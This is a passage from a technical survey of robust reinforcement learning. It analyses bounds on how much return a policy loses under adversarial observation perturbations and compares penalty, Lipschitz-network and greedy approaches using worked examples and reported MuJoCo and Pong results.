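The experiments used three simulated MuJoCo robots, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, with five training runs per setting. They compared networks pruned by four methods with unpruned networks trained under the same robustness penalty. At each method's best pruning level, average return under attack was 22% to 35% higher than without pruning on Hopper and HalfCheetah, while nominal return stayed between 90% and 102% of the unpruned level. On Walker2d, average return under attack ranged from 10% lower to 37% higher. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of pruning, because the best level was chosen for having the highest average of nominal and attacked returns.

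The worst training runs are more direct evidence against the claim in the paper's title. Pruning increased their return under attack in only three of the twelve combinations of robot and pruning method. On Walker2d, three of the four methods reduced that return to between 22% and 68% of the unpruned level.

### Penalties that reduce sensitivity during training

The theorem has influenced how policies are trained more than how they are certified. Zhang and colleagues add to the usual objective a penalty equal to the Kullback-Leibler divergence between $\pi(\cdot\mid s)$ and $\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)$, evaluated at the false observation $\hat s$ that makes it largest. By Pinsker's inequality, a small divergence implies a small total variation distance. For a Gaussian policy with fixed noise, the penalty is the squared shift of the mean action divided by twice the variance. A low penalty does not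 prove robustness, because the algorithm sums the penalty over the states in its training data, whereas the theorem uses the maximum over all states.

They tested the penalty with PPO, a widely used algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. On a simulated humanoid, the ordinary policy's score fell from 5,271 without an attack to 884 under the strongest of five attacks, while the score of a policy trained with the penalty fell from 6,624 to 6,074. On Walker2d, the ordinary policy fell from 4,620 to 914 and a policy trained with the penalty fell from 4,912 to 2,468. Such tests can only underestimate the fragility gap, since a stronger attack may exist.

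Andam and colleagues prove bounds that link this penalty to two competing methods. They first restate the corrected theorem using the average total variation over the states the undisturbed policy visits, instead of the maximum over all states. The average suits how the algorithm computes the penalty, and it allows a policy to be erratic in states it rarely reaches.

Their bound for the method called Radial uses the advantage $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. If $\bar D$ is the average total variation and $A_{\max}$ the largest advantage in absolute size, the fragility gap is at most

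$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[-A^\pi(s,a)\big]+\frac{2\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\bar D,$$

where the states are those the undisturbed policy visits and the actions are those it takes under attack. The expectation is what Radial tries to keep small, and the other term is the familiar penalty. With advantages of at most 1 in size, $\gamma = 0.99$ and a total variation of 0.01 in every state, the penalty term alone is 198. The one-step derivation above limits the whole gap to 2.

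The bound for the other method, WocaR-RL, adds nothing to the corrected theorem. WocaR-RL favours actions that keep a high value under attack, and the bound subtracts the average advantage of the policy's own actions over its attacked ones, divided by $1-\gamma$. By an identity of Kakade and Langford that the paper also uses, this quantity is exactly the fragility gap. The inequality therefore amounts to

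$$\text{gap}\ \le\ -\,\text{gap} + 2\times\text{(corrected bound)},$$

which rearranges to the corrected bound. It gives no separate reason to combine the two methods, although the combination works well in practice. On HalfCheetah, adding the divergence penalty to WocaR-RL raised the lowest return across three families of attack from $-89$ to 4,397.

Andam and colleagues learn the weight of the penalty during training, whereas earlier methods fix it after trying several values. They maximise nominal return subject to a constraint that the bound on the fragility gap stay below a chosen fraction of the current return, and treat the weight as the Lagrange multiplier of that constraint. The weight rises while the policy violates the constraint and falls once it satisfies it.

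Applied exactly, the constraint is very strict. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and a tolerance of 20%, the average total variation must be below 0.001 even for a policy that earns the maximum return. In practice, the algorithm uses the largest reward in the current data, rescales the gradients and drops the terms for the change in policy between updates. The constraint therefore influences training but does not guarantee that the trained policy stays within the tolerance.

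The learned weight often helped. On Walker2d, the policy with a fixed divergence penalty scored 6,129 without an attack and 401 against the worst of 2,328 trained attackers. With a learned weight, it scored 5,763 without an attack and 3,866 at worst. On HalfCheetah, the learned weight raised the score without an attack from 4,903 to 4,983 and the worst score under attack from 3,796 to 4,802. A stricter tolerance was not always safer. For the Radial variant on HalfCheetah, lowering the tolerance from 20% to 10% cut the return under one family of attacks from 4,680 to 888.

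### Why a small fragility gap is not enough

A policy can have a small fragility gap simply because it is bad at the task. Zhang and colleagues also trained PPO on attacked observations at every step, without the penalty. On Hopper, the resulting policy scored 6.1 without an attack and 3.6 with one, a measured gap of 2.5. The ordinary policy scored 3,168 and 734, a gap of 2,434.

The results of Andam and colleagues include a milder case. On Hopper, learning the weight of the divergence penalty halved the gap between the nominal return and the worst return under attack, from 2,427 to 1,202. The gap shrank only because the nominal return fell, from 3,555 to 2,276. The worst return under attack also fell, from 1,129 to 1,074.

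In the three-state example, policies that ignore their observations have no fragility gap, but their returns differ widely. Starting from state 1, a policy that always stays earns 0, one that tosses a coin earns 50, and one that moves on with probability 0.1 earns 60.7.

To bound the loss from robustness, a designer has to count a policy's nominal shortfall as well as its gap. For any policy $\pi$,

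$$J_0(\pi^0)-J_0(\pi^R)\ \le\ \big[J_0(\pi^0)-J_0(\pi)\big]+\big[J_0(\pi)-J_U(\pi)\big],$$

because the right-hand side equals $J_0(\pi^0)-J_U(\pi)$, and no policy has a better worst-case return than $\pi^R$. Putting in the nominal optimum for the three-state example gives a bound of 100, since the attack takes everything from it. Putting in the policy that moves on with probability 0.1 gives $39.3 + 0$, so a robust policy that starts in state 1 gives up at most 39.3.

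## The return given up by restricting the policy to smooth functions

A policy that hardly reacts to its observations is difficult to attack, but it may also earn a low return. For a policy $\pi$ from a class of smooth policies, the nominal shortfall $J_0(\pi^0)-J_0(\pi)$ is the return given up for smoothness. As for any policy, this shortfall plus the fragility gap of $\pi$ is an upper bound on the return lost to robustness. The bound also holds if the designer looks for the robust policy only inside the class, because that policy's worst-case return is still at least $J_U(\pi)$. *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) adds up the same two parts for policies that imitate an expert, where the shortfall from smoothness is the error that a smooth imitator makes in copying the expert.

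A simple betting problem shows how much return a policy can lose by being restricted to smooth functions. At each step, the agent sees a number $x$, drawn uniformly between $-1$ and 1 and independent of everything before it. The agent then chooses "right" for a reward of $x$ or "left" for a reward of $-x$. The best policy chooses "right" when $x$ is positive and "left" when it is negative. It earns 0.5 per step on average, which gives an expected discounted return of 50 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

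To guarantee that attacks of radius 0.05 reduce the return by at most 10 at this discount factor, the bound for smooth policies required $L_\pi$ to be at most 0.02. The best policy within this limit answers "right" with probability $0.5+0.01x$. Its average reward per step is $L_\pi/3$, which adds up to 0.67, so it gives up 49.3 of the 50 to limit the loss from attacks to 10. A looser limit on $L_\pi$ gives up much less return in this problem. For $L_\pi$ of 1 or more, the best smooth policy gives up $1/(6L_\pi^2)$ per step, which totals only 0.17 at $L_\pi=10$.

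### Softening the choice between actions

Bukharin and colleagues prove a general bound on this cost for finitely many actions. They assume the L1 condition on transition probabilities, under which every action-value function has a Lipschitz constant of at most $L_Q = L_r+\gamma L_P/(1-\gamma)$. For every $\eta>0$ there is then a policy with

$$V^*(s)-V^\pi(s)\le\frac{2\eta}{1-\gamma}\qquad\text{and}\qquad L_\pi\le\frac{|A|\log|A|\,L_Q}{\eta},$$

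where $|A|$ is the number of actions. A designer who accepts a larger $\eta$ gets a smoother policy.

The policy is a softmax over the optimal action-values, taking action $a$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q^*(s,a))$, where $\beta=\log|A|/\eta$. It nearly always takes the best action when one is clearly best, but near states where two actions are almost equally good, the probabilities shift gradually from one to the other as the state changes.

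The softmax loses so little return because, of all ways to randomise in a state, it maximises the expected action-value plus $1/\beta$ times the entropy, a measure of randomness that lies between 0 and $\log|A|$. Always taking the best action has zero entropy, so the softmax can fall short of it by at most $\log|A|/\beta=\eta$ in expected action-value. Summed over discounted steps, these shortfalls total at most $\eta/(1-\gamma)$, half the theorem's figure.

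Bukharin and colleagues' published proof is different and contains a slip. It needs the actions that are worse than the best by more than $\eta$ to have a combined probability of at most $\eta$, but with this $\beta$ its estimate only shows that the probability is at most 1. The theorem is still correct. Epasto, Mahdian and colleagues (2020) state the required bound on the softmax in *Optimal Approximation* and credit it to McSherry and Talwar.

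The number of actions enters the smoothness bound in two places. The factor $\log|A|$ comes from the choice of $\beta$, since many slightly inferior actions can together take a lot of probability from the best one. The factor $|A|$ appears because moving the state by a distance $d$ changes each action-value by at most $L_Qd$, and the proof adds these changes over all actions.

It is enough to track the largest change. The probability of an action changes at a rate of $\beta$ times that probability, times the amount by which the change in its value exceeds the average change. Summed over actions, this is $\beta$ times the average deviation of numbers that all lie between $-L_Qd$ and $L_Qd$, which cannot exceed $L_Qd$. Hence

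$$L_\pi\le\frac{\log|A|\,L_Q}{\eta}.$$

Epasto and colleagues prove that the remaining logarithm is unavoidable when changes in the values are measured this way. Any rule that always comes within $\eta$ of the maximum then has a Lipschitz constant of order at least $\log|A|/\eta$.

The difference between the two bounds matters for the teams of agents that Bukharin and colleagues study, because their theorem treats the team as one agent that chooses a joint action. Four agents with four actions each have 256 joint actions, which gives a factor of about 1,420 in the original bound and about 5.5 in the sharper one.

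In the betting problem, $L_Q=1$. For a policy with $L_\pi=10$ at $\gamma=0.99$, the original theorem bounds the lost return at 27.7, while the actual minimum loss is 0.17. The bound is much larger because it must also hold for problems in which the agent is always near a tie between actions. In the betting problem, the agent is near a tie only when $x$ is close to zero, where choosing the wrong action loses little return.

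### Adding the two bounds

Bukharin and colleagues do not combine this theorem with their observation bound, which limits the fragility gap of an $L_\pi$-smooth policy to $2L_\pi\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. Adding the two gives

$$J_0(\pi^0)-J_U(\pi)\ \le\ \frac{2\eta}{1-\gamma}+\frac{2|A|\log|A|\,L_Q\,\varepsilon}{\eta\,(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The cost of smoothness grows with $\eta$ and the limit on the fragility gap falls with it. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, which happens at

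$$\eta=\sqrt{\frac{|A|\log|A|\,L_Q\,\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}},$$

and the bound on the total is then

$$\frac{4\sqrt{|A|\log|A|\,L_Q\,\varepsilon}}{(1-\gamma)^{3/2}}.$$

The bound grows as $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so halving it requires sensors four times as accurate. For four actions, $L_Q=1$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the best $\eta$ is about 0.24 and the bound is about 9.4. Returns lie between $-10$ and 10, so an error of one part in a thousand could apparently reduce the return by almost half of its possible range.

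Using the sharper version of each component bound, including the observation bound without its unnecessary factor of 2, reduces the total to $2\sqrt{\log|A|\,L_Q\,\varepsilon}/(1-\gamma)^{3/2}$. The total is then about 2.4 in the same example, but it still grows as $\sqrt\varepsilon$.

### A policy that jumps can still be robust

The square root disappears if the agent does not smooth its policy at all. Suppose it knows $Q^*$ exactly and always takes the best action for the state it observes. The true state is $s$, the agent observes $\hat s$ within $\varepsilon$ of it, $\hat a$ is the best action at $\hat s$ and $a^*$ is the best action at $s$. Then

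$$Q^*(s,\hat a)\ \ge\ Q^*(\hat s,\hat a)-L_Q\varepsilon\ \ge\ Q^*(\hat s,a^*)-L_Q\varepsilon\ \ge\ Q^*(s,a^*)-2L_Q\varepsilon.$$

The outer steps use the smoothness of $Q^*$, and the middle one holds because $\hat a$ is best at $\hat s$. Each decision under attack therefore costs at most $2L_Q\varepsilon$, measured against optimal play from the true state. Summing over discounted steps gives

$$J_0(\pi^0)-J_U(\pi^0)\ \le\ \frac{2L_Q\,\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

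This greedy policy is nominally optimal, so it gives up no return for smoothness and the whole amount is the fragility gap. It is also discontinuous, so it has no finite $L_\pi$ and the total-variation bound gives no guarantee for it. The table compares the bounds for four actions, $L_Q=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$.

| ε | Softmax, published constants | Softmax, sharper constants | Greedy policy with exact $Q^*$ |
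|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.0002 |
| 0.0001 | 3.0 | 0.74 | 0.002 |
| 0.001 | 9.4 | 2.4 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 30 | 7.4 | 0.2 |

A small observation error can switch the greedy policy to another action only where the two actions are almost equally good. The observation bound for smooth policies ignores this. The softmax policy also does better than its bound suggests, because the same argument limits the total return it gives up to at most $(\eta+2L_Q\varepsilon)/(1-\gamma)$. This limit has no term that grows as $\eta$ shrinks, so the trade-off that produced $\sqrt\varepsilon$ comes from adding two separate worst cases and is not a property of the policy itself.

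In the betting problem, smoothing lowers the return both with and without an attack. At $\gamma=0.9$ the greedy policy earns 5 without an attack and 4.975 under the worst attack of radius 0.05. The best policy with $L_\pi=10$ earns 4.983 without an attack and 4.944 with one. The adversary can hurt the greedy policy only when $x$ is within 0.05 of zero, but it can shift the smooth policy's probabilities whenever $x$ is within 0.15 of zero.

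A smooth model can thus make even a non-smooth policy robust, provided the action-values are exact. Learned action-values have errors, and smoothing the policy may help when these errors vary sharply between neighbouring states.

Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems*, prove a similar linear bound for tasks with a fixed number of steps. The agent applies the optimal policy for perfectly observed states to an observation that is within $r$ of the true state. Its cost exceeds that of the best policy that has to rely on the same noisy observations by at most

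$$2r\Big[L_c+\sum\big((1+L_P)K+L_c\big)\Big],$$

where $L_c$ is the Lipschitz constant of the cost, $L_P$ that of the transitions in Wasserstein distance, $K$ that of the optimal value function at the next step, and the sum runs over the remaining steps. The greedy argument carries over to their setting and replaces $1+L_P$ with $L_P$. With $L_c=1$ and $L_P=0.5$, $K$ is at most 2, and far from the end of the task the bound falls from $8r$ to $4r$ per step. The argument also compares the agent with the best policy under perfect observation, which is a harder standard.

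The bound from Bozkurt and colleagues requires only the average observation error to be small. If a sensor is accurate to 0.001 on 99% of readings and off by as much as 1 on the rest, regardless of what the agent has seen before, then $r$ in the bound is about 0.011. They also point out that an agent that treats every observation as exact will never give up reward to get a more accurate one, even when giving up a little would reveal the true state.

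### Environments with jumps

If rewards or transitions are discontinuous, $Q^*$ may have no finite Lipschitz constant, and in that case neither the softmax theorem nor the greedy argument gives a bound. Both policies can then do badly, as a modified betting problem shows. Suppose the right answer pays 1 and the wrong answer $-1$, however small $x$ is, and $x$ is always either 0.0005 or $-0.0005$. At $\gamma=0.9$ the greedy policy earns 10 without an attack, but an adversary with $\varepsilon=0.001$ can reverse every observation and reduce its return to $-10$. The best policy with $L_\pi=10$ barely distinguishes the two cases, so it earns only 0.05 without an attack and $-0.05$ with one. Compared with the greedy policy, it gives up 9.95 of nominal return and improves the worst case by the same amount.

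Bukharin and colleagues likewise remark that optimal policies in non-smooth environments are typically not robust, and that a smooth policy can outperform them under perturbation. But the size of the effect depends on how often the agent is near a jump. If $x$ is again uniform between $-1$ and 1, the attack lowers the greedy policy's return by only 0.02, while the policy with $L_\pi=10$ gives up 0.5 even without an attack.

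Bukharin and colleagues expect many tasks to be smooth in most states. Their example is a simulated lunar lander, which earns a smooth reward in flight and a lump sum when it lands or crashes. They argue that a preference for smooth policies should introduce little bias in such tasks, but they don't prove a bound. A proof would have to bound how much time the agent spends near jumps in reward, and an adversary may be able to increase that time.

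### What wide networks can represent

The softmax theorem shows that a good smooth policy exists, but a neural network might not be able to represent it. Bukharin and colleagues address this with a result on function approximation. If the target function of $d$ inputs has bounded derivatives up to some order $k\ge2$, all at most 1 in size, then a sufficiently wide ReLU network comes within $\tau$ of it everywhere and has a Lipschitz constant of at most

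$$1+\sqrt d\,\tau^{1-1/k}.$$

The version in the paper's appendix has $\tau$ in place of $\tau^{1-1/k}$, for small $\tau$. Both versions show that the network can be accurate without being much steeper than the target. Restricting the policy to networks then adds only an approximation error to the return lost by requiring smoothness, and this error shrinks as the network gets wider.

The difficulty is the required width, which is $\tau^{-d/(k-1)}$ up to constants and logarithms. For a robot with 17 observed numbers, a target with two bounded derivatives and an accuracy of 0.1, this gives $10^{17}$ units per layer. The softmax policy may also not be smooth enough to qualify as a target. It inherits its smoothness from $Q^*$, which the theory only shows to be Lipschitz, and taking a maximum over actions tends to create kinks where a second derivative does not exist. The result also does not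 show whether training finds the network.

Bukharin and colleagues compared policy networks with 32, 64, 128 and 256 hidden units, tuned to perform similarly under light perturbation. When the test environment moved further from the training environment, the networks with 32 and 64 units deteriorated much more than the wider ones. The networks with 128 and 256 units were about equally robust, so in practice widths far below the theorem's requirement sufficed.

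### Networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound

A designer can build the limit on steepness into the network instead of encouraging it with a penalty. Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024), in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, measured how much return this gives up on two tasks. In the first, a motor swings a pendulum upright, and the optimal policy reverses the torque abruptly at certain positions and speeds. An unconstrained network scored $-153$, and one with a Lipschitz bound of 4 scored $-157$. With a measurement delay of a tenth of a second, or under a small attack, only the bounded policy could still hold the pendulum upright. Tightening the bound to 3 noticeably harmed performance.

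On the video game Pong, where 21 is a perfect score, the return given up depended heavily on how the network enforced its smoothness bound. The unconstrained network scored 20.1 and lost to attacks with an average size of 19.5, measured as a Euclidean distance between images.

| Lipschitz bound | Score, spectral normalisation | Score, Cayley layers | Score, Sandwich layers | Smallest attack that beats Sandwich |
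|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −20.2 | 13.6 | 17.5 | 183 |
| 10 | −19.4 | 17.8 | 19.5 | over 200 |
| 20 | −18.7 | 20.0 | 20.2 | 99 |
| 60 | 1.2 | 20.6 | 20.6 | 58 |
| 100 | 14.8 | 20.4 | 20.2 | 43 |

Spectral normalisation rescales each weight matrix so that it never lengthens an input. Cayley layers use orthogonal matrices, which preserve length. Sandwich layers limit the steepness of each layer as a whole, which leaves the individual matrices freer. With its steepness bounded at 10, the Sandwich network gave up 0.6 points of return and withstood attacks more than ten times as large.

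Much of the return lost under spectral normalisation came from how the layers restrict the network or slow its training, not from smoothness alone. Barbara and colleagues searched for the steepest response of each trained network. The spectrally normalised network with a bound of 60 reached a steepness of at least 24.7 and scored 1.2, while the Sandwich network with a bound of 20 reached only 12.4 in the same search and scored 20.2. Barbara and colleagues suspect that the networks with a bound of 5 had not finished training, so even the Sandwich figures may overstate the return lost to smoothness. The attacks change the policy's output as much as possible instead of minimising its score, so stronger attacks may exist.

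For a policy that outputs a definite action, such as a motor torque, Wu and colleagues give an explicit bound on the fragility gap. With rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$, it is at most

$$\frac{L_\pi\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\Big(L_r+\frac{\gamma R_{\max}L_P}{1-\gamma}\Big).$$

A false observation moves the action by at most $L_\pi\varepsilon$, and the bracket limits how much the action-value changes per unit of action. $L_r$ and $L_P$ also cover changes in the action, and $L_P$ measures transitions in total variation. This bound works for deterministic policies, where the bound based on total variation between policies fails. However, measuring transitions in total variation, like the L1 condition, rules out most deterministic simulators, including the MuJoCo robots on which Wu and colleagues tested their method.

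For softmax policies, they bound the total variation by $n^2/2$ times the Lipschitz constant of the network's scores, where $n$ is the number of actions. Tracking the largest change in a score, as in the softmax argument above, reduces the factor $n^2/2$ to $1/2$. They note that a policy with a large Lipschitz constant is not necessarily fragile, and the greedy policy is an example.

A single Lipschitz constant for the whole input space is a crude restriction. In the betting problem, for example, the policy needs to be steep only near zero. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) argues that no single constant suits every region, so a global limit can rule out the optimal policy. According to *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026), earlier work on humanoid robots used Lipschitz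 constraints mainly to stop the robots from oscillating, and typically applied the same limit in every direction of the observation space.

### Fixing the permitted loss in advance

The designer can also choose an acceptable nominal loss and train for as much robustness as that allows. *Observational Robustness and Invariances in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives* (Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues, 2022) gives a method that searches, among policies whose nominal return is within a tolerance $b$ of the optimum, for the one that random observation noise affects least. If training finds the global optimum, the nominal loss is at most $b$ by construction, with no smoothness assumption and no factor of the horizon. If training finds only a local optimum, the guarantee is relative to that optimum. The paper's convergence theorem has the inequality backwards, so every policy satisfies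 it, but the problem statement has it right.

In the betting problem at $\gamma=0.9$, a tolerance of 1% allows a nominal loss of 0.05, and the flattest policy within that tolerance has $L_\pi\approx5.8$. But flatness is only a proxy for robustness, and Jarne Ornia and colleagues also try a more direct objective. It penalises the expected drop in action-value when noise changes the action, so a policy can switch abruptly between equally good actions without penalty.

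They tested both objectives on small grid worlds with lava or moving obstacles, aiming to keep 99% of the nominal return. On one lava course, ordinary PPO had a median return of 0.95 without noise and 0.50 under strong noise. The flatness objective with the cap had 0.93 and 0.92, and the divergence penalty of Zhang and colleagues, which has no cap, had 0.88 and 0.64. In the obstacle task, which used a simpler training algorithm, the direct objective kept the full nominal return of 0.91 and reached 0.56 under strong noise. The flatness objectives reached 0.88 to 0.89 without noise and at most 0.45 under strong noise. Results varied widely between training runs, and the cap held only approximately, with several medians more than 1% below the ordinary policy's return.

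Nie and colleagues maximise nominal return subject to the best action's score leading by at least $2\varepsilon$ in every state, which would reduce the fragility gap to zero. In practice, they train an ordinary network without attacks and then train a Lipschitz network to copy its choices. The training loss widens the lead only in states where the copy already agrees with the original, so a weight in that loss sets how much return is traded for robustness, and the method puts no limit on how much nominal return is lost.

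*Robust Satisficing* addresses errors in the model instead of the observations. It lets the decision maker specify an acceptable loss of optimality in exchange for withstanding greater uncertainty. *Robust Satisficing MDPs* (Ruan, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to Markov decision processes. The designer sets a target return and imposes a soft constraint that the policy reach it even when the transition probabilities are wrong. In the paper's experiments, the policies reached targets much higher than the best worst-case return of an ordinary robust policy.

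## Whether robustness to false observations must cost anything

Restricting a policy to smooth functions can greatly reduce its return, but it is only one way to make a policy robust. If the designer may choose any policy, the loss may be smaller, or zero. One theorem shows that there may be no policy that is best under attack from every state, while another shows that the nominally optimal policy is already robust. Both theorems can hold because they make different assumptions about which false observations the adversary can produce.

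### A problem in which no policy is best from every state

In the earlier three-state problem of Zhang and colleagues, the agent earns a reward of 1 for leaving state 1 and for staying in state 2 or 3. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the policy that is optimal without an adversary has a return of 100. An adversary that can show the agent any state in place of the true one cuts that return to 0.

A single mistake reduces the return only slightly. In state 1, moving on immediately gives a return of 100, and staying for one step before moving on gives 99. The attack eliminates the entire return because it causes a mistake at every step, and the discounted losses add up to 100.

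The adversary can always show the policy the same state, which makes the policy act with the same probabilities everywhere. Its worst-case return is therefore no higher than that of some policy that ignores its observations. So to find the best worst-case return, we only need to compare policies that move on with a fixed probability $p$.

| Probability of moving on | Return from state 1 | Return from state 2 | Return from state 3 |
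|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |

Zhang and colleagues use this example to prove that an optimal robust policy, meaning one that is best from every state, need not exist. Such a policy would have to return 100 from states 2 and 3, so it would have to stay there whatever the adversary showed it, including state 1. But then it would also stay in state 1 and earn nothing from there, whereas choosing actions by coin toss earns 50.

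The example also shows that randomising can help. Six of the eight deterministic policies stay after some observations and move on after others, and the adversary reduces the return of all six to zero. The other two are the first and last rows of the table, and each does worse than the coin toss from at least one of the three states.

The theorem concerns a conflict between starting states, which is different from a loss of nominal return. If the agent always starts in state 2, the robust policy stays forever and earns the full 100, so it gives up no return. If the agent always starts in state 1, the best choice of $p$ is just under 0.1, and the robust policy gives up 39.3. If the agent starts in each state with equal probability, the robust policy's average return is $100(2-p)/3$, so always staying is best and gives up 33.3.

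These losses also depend on the agent having no memory. An agent that knows it starts in state 1 can move on once and then stay, which earns 100 without using its observations. An agent that does not know where it started, but can see its rewards, can begin by staying. If the reward is 1, it keeps staying. If the reward is 0, the agent must be in state 1, so it moves on and then stays. This earns 99 from state 1 and 100 from the others, whatever the adversary shows. Zhang and colleagues suggest studying policies with memory in future work.

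### When false observations leave the best action unchanged

An adversary that can show any state in place of any other is very strong. A sensor error is usually small, and the best action for the false reading is often the best action for the true state too. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, turn this into a condition. For problems with finitely many actions, they define the intrinsic neighbourhood of a state $s$ as

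$$B^*(s) = \big\{\hat s\in B(s):\ \arg\max_a Q^*(\hat s,a)=\arg\max_a Q^*(s,a)\big\},$$

where $B(s)$ contains all false observations within $\varepsilon$ of $s$. The adversary may only show states in $B^*(s)$, which have the same set of best actions as the true one.

They prove that the nominally optimal policy is then robust from every state, and that its worst-case return equals its nominal return. A policy that takes a best action for the state it observes also takes a best action for the true state, so it acts optimally at every step under any permitted attack. No policy can have a higher worst-case return, because the adversary may leave the observations unchanged, so the value gap and the loss from robustness are both zero.

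The proof is short because the definition excludes exactly the false observations that can do harm. In the three-state problem, for example, the adversary could only exchange states 2 and 3, and staying is best in both. The theorem's practical importance depends on how many harmful observations the definition excludes.

Li and colleagues answer this with a second theorem. Call a state exceptional if $B^*(s)$ differs from $B(s)$, which means that some state within $\varepsilon$ has different best actions. Let $T$ be the set of states where two or more actions tie for best. Let $D$ be the set of states where the action-value of some action is discontinuous and the best actions change arbitrarily close by. Then every exceptional state lies within $\varepsilon$ of $T$ or $D$:

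$$E_\varepsilon\ \subseteq\ (T\cup D)+B_\varepsilon .$$

This is because the best actions must change somewhere on a straight line from a true state to a false one with different best actions. If the action-values are continuous at that point, the old and new best actions have equal values there, so they tie. Otherwise, the action-values jump at that point.

This argument needs the line to stay inside the state space, a condition missing from the theorem. Suppose the states form two intervals separated by a narrow gap, with one action best throughout the first interval and another throughout the second. Even without ties or jumps, the states bordering the gap are exceptional whenever $\varepsilon$ is larger than the gap's width.

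### How many states are exceptional

Li and colleagues conclude from this theorem that exceptional states are negligible in complex tasks. They argue that ties are almost absent in such tasks and jumps are rare, so the exceptional states in a $d$-dimensional state space have a volume of order $\varepsilon^d$. They infer that their model applies wherever Zhang and colleagues' model does.

The order $\varepsilon^d$ is right if ties and jumps occur only at isolated points, because the volume within $\varepsilon$ of a point is proportional to $\varepsilon^d$. But ties are usually not isolated. Suppose the action-values are continuous, the state space is connected, and each of two actions is the only best one somewhere. Every path between the two regions must then cross a tie, so the ties form a boundary between them. In a $d$-dimensional space, this boundary typically has dimension $d-1$, like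 a curve across a sheet of paper. The states within $\varepsilon$ of it form a slab about $2\varepsilon$ thick, so their volume is of order $\varepsilon$ in any number of dimensions. Li and colleagues' own proof of another result includes an example in which the states open to attack have a measure of about $2\varepsilon$.

The exceptional share of the volume depends heavily on where the best action changes. Suppose a state has 17 coordinates between 0 and 1, and the adversary can change each coordinate by up to 0.05. The states that close to a single point make up $0.1^{17} = 10^{-17}$ of the volume. If the best action instead changes where the first coordinate passes one half, 10% of the volume is exceptional. If it changes where the sum of all the coordinates passes 8.5, the adversary can shift the sum by 0.85, and about 52% of the volume is exceptional. With this last kind of boundary,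 the exceptional share rises as dimensions are added.

The zero-loss result does not carry over usefully to most robot control, because the theorems assume finitely many actions and motor torque is continuous. The best torque usually changes a little whenever the robot's position does, so two nearby states rarely have exactly the same best action unless the motor is at its limit. Nearly every state is then exceptional, and its intrinsic neighbourhood may contain little more than the state itself.

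### What a mistake costs near a boundary

Volume alone does not determine how much return an attack removes. If the nominally optimal policy is under attack and visits states $s_t$ and takes actions $a_t$, its fragility gap is exactly

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big].$$

Each term is zero if the agent takes a best action and otherwise equals the value lost by not taking one. The sum therefore depends on how often the agent visits exceptional states and how much value a wrong action loses there.

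When action-values are continuous, mistakes near a tie lose little return, which is also why the greedy policy had a loss bound linear in $\varepsilon$. The loss is smaller still if the agent is near a tie only occasionally. In the earlier betting problem, where $x$ is uniform between $-1$ and 1 and the agent bets on its sign, a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the states is exceptional. A mistake in these states loses $\varepsilon$ on average, so the attack lowers the return by $\varepsilon^2$ per step. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, 5% of the states are exceptional, but the policy loses only 0.5% of its return.

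Robustness can still lower the nominal return in a smooth problem. Suppose going right gives a reward of $x$ when $x$ is positive and $10x$ when it is negative, while going left gives zero. The nominally optimal policy switches from left to right at $x=0$. The robust policy switches at $x = 9\varepsilon/11$, because wrongly going right loses ten times as much reward as wrongly going left at the same distance from zero. For $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the robust policy lowers the nominal return of 2.5 by 0.004 and raises the worst-case return from 2.431 to 2.477. The nominal loss is of order $\varepsilon^2$, small enough that a designer could ignore it.

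Jumps in the action-values are far more dangerous. Consider the earlier version of the betting problem, where the right answer earns 1, the wrong one earns $-1$, and $x$ is always 0.0005 or $-0.0005$, here with equal probability. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the exceptional states take up only 0.1% of the range from $-1$ to 1, yet the agent is always in one of them. The adversary can substitute either value for the other, so no policy without memory has a worst-case return above 0. The policies that reach 0 treat both values alike, so they also earn 0 without an attack. At $\gamma = 0.9$, they give up the entire nominal return of 10. Memory cannot help if the draws are independent.

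This example is extreme, but good policies often operate close to a jump. The shortest route around an obstacle runs along its edge, and Zhang and colleagues illustrate their model with a car that hits a wall because its position reading is slightly off. Li and colleagues point out that in tasks with sparse rewards, the set of states where jumps occur has zero volume, but an optimal policy can still go near those states often. Action-values that are continuous but very steep cause almost the same losses as a jump.

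### What adversarial training gives up on four robots

Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, found that robust training often lowers return a great deal, although it should lower it only a little if most of the possible loss comes from such special cases. They used the PPO algorithm to train simulated MuJoCo robots with standard training, which maximises the nominal return, and with adversarial training, which maximises the return under the strongest attack that the algorithm can find at each stage.

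Li and colleagues trained 17 agents per method and reported the median one. Each pair in the table gives the average return without an attack, then the lowest average return under six kinds of attack. The table also includes their own bilevel method and the divergence penalty of Zhang and colleagues, retrained for comparison.

| Robot and radius | Standard | Adversarial | Divergence penalty | Bilevel |
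|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,518 / 1,286 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,875 / 997 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
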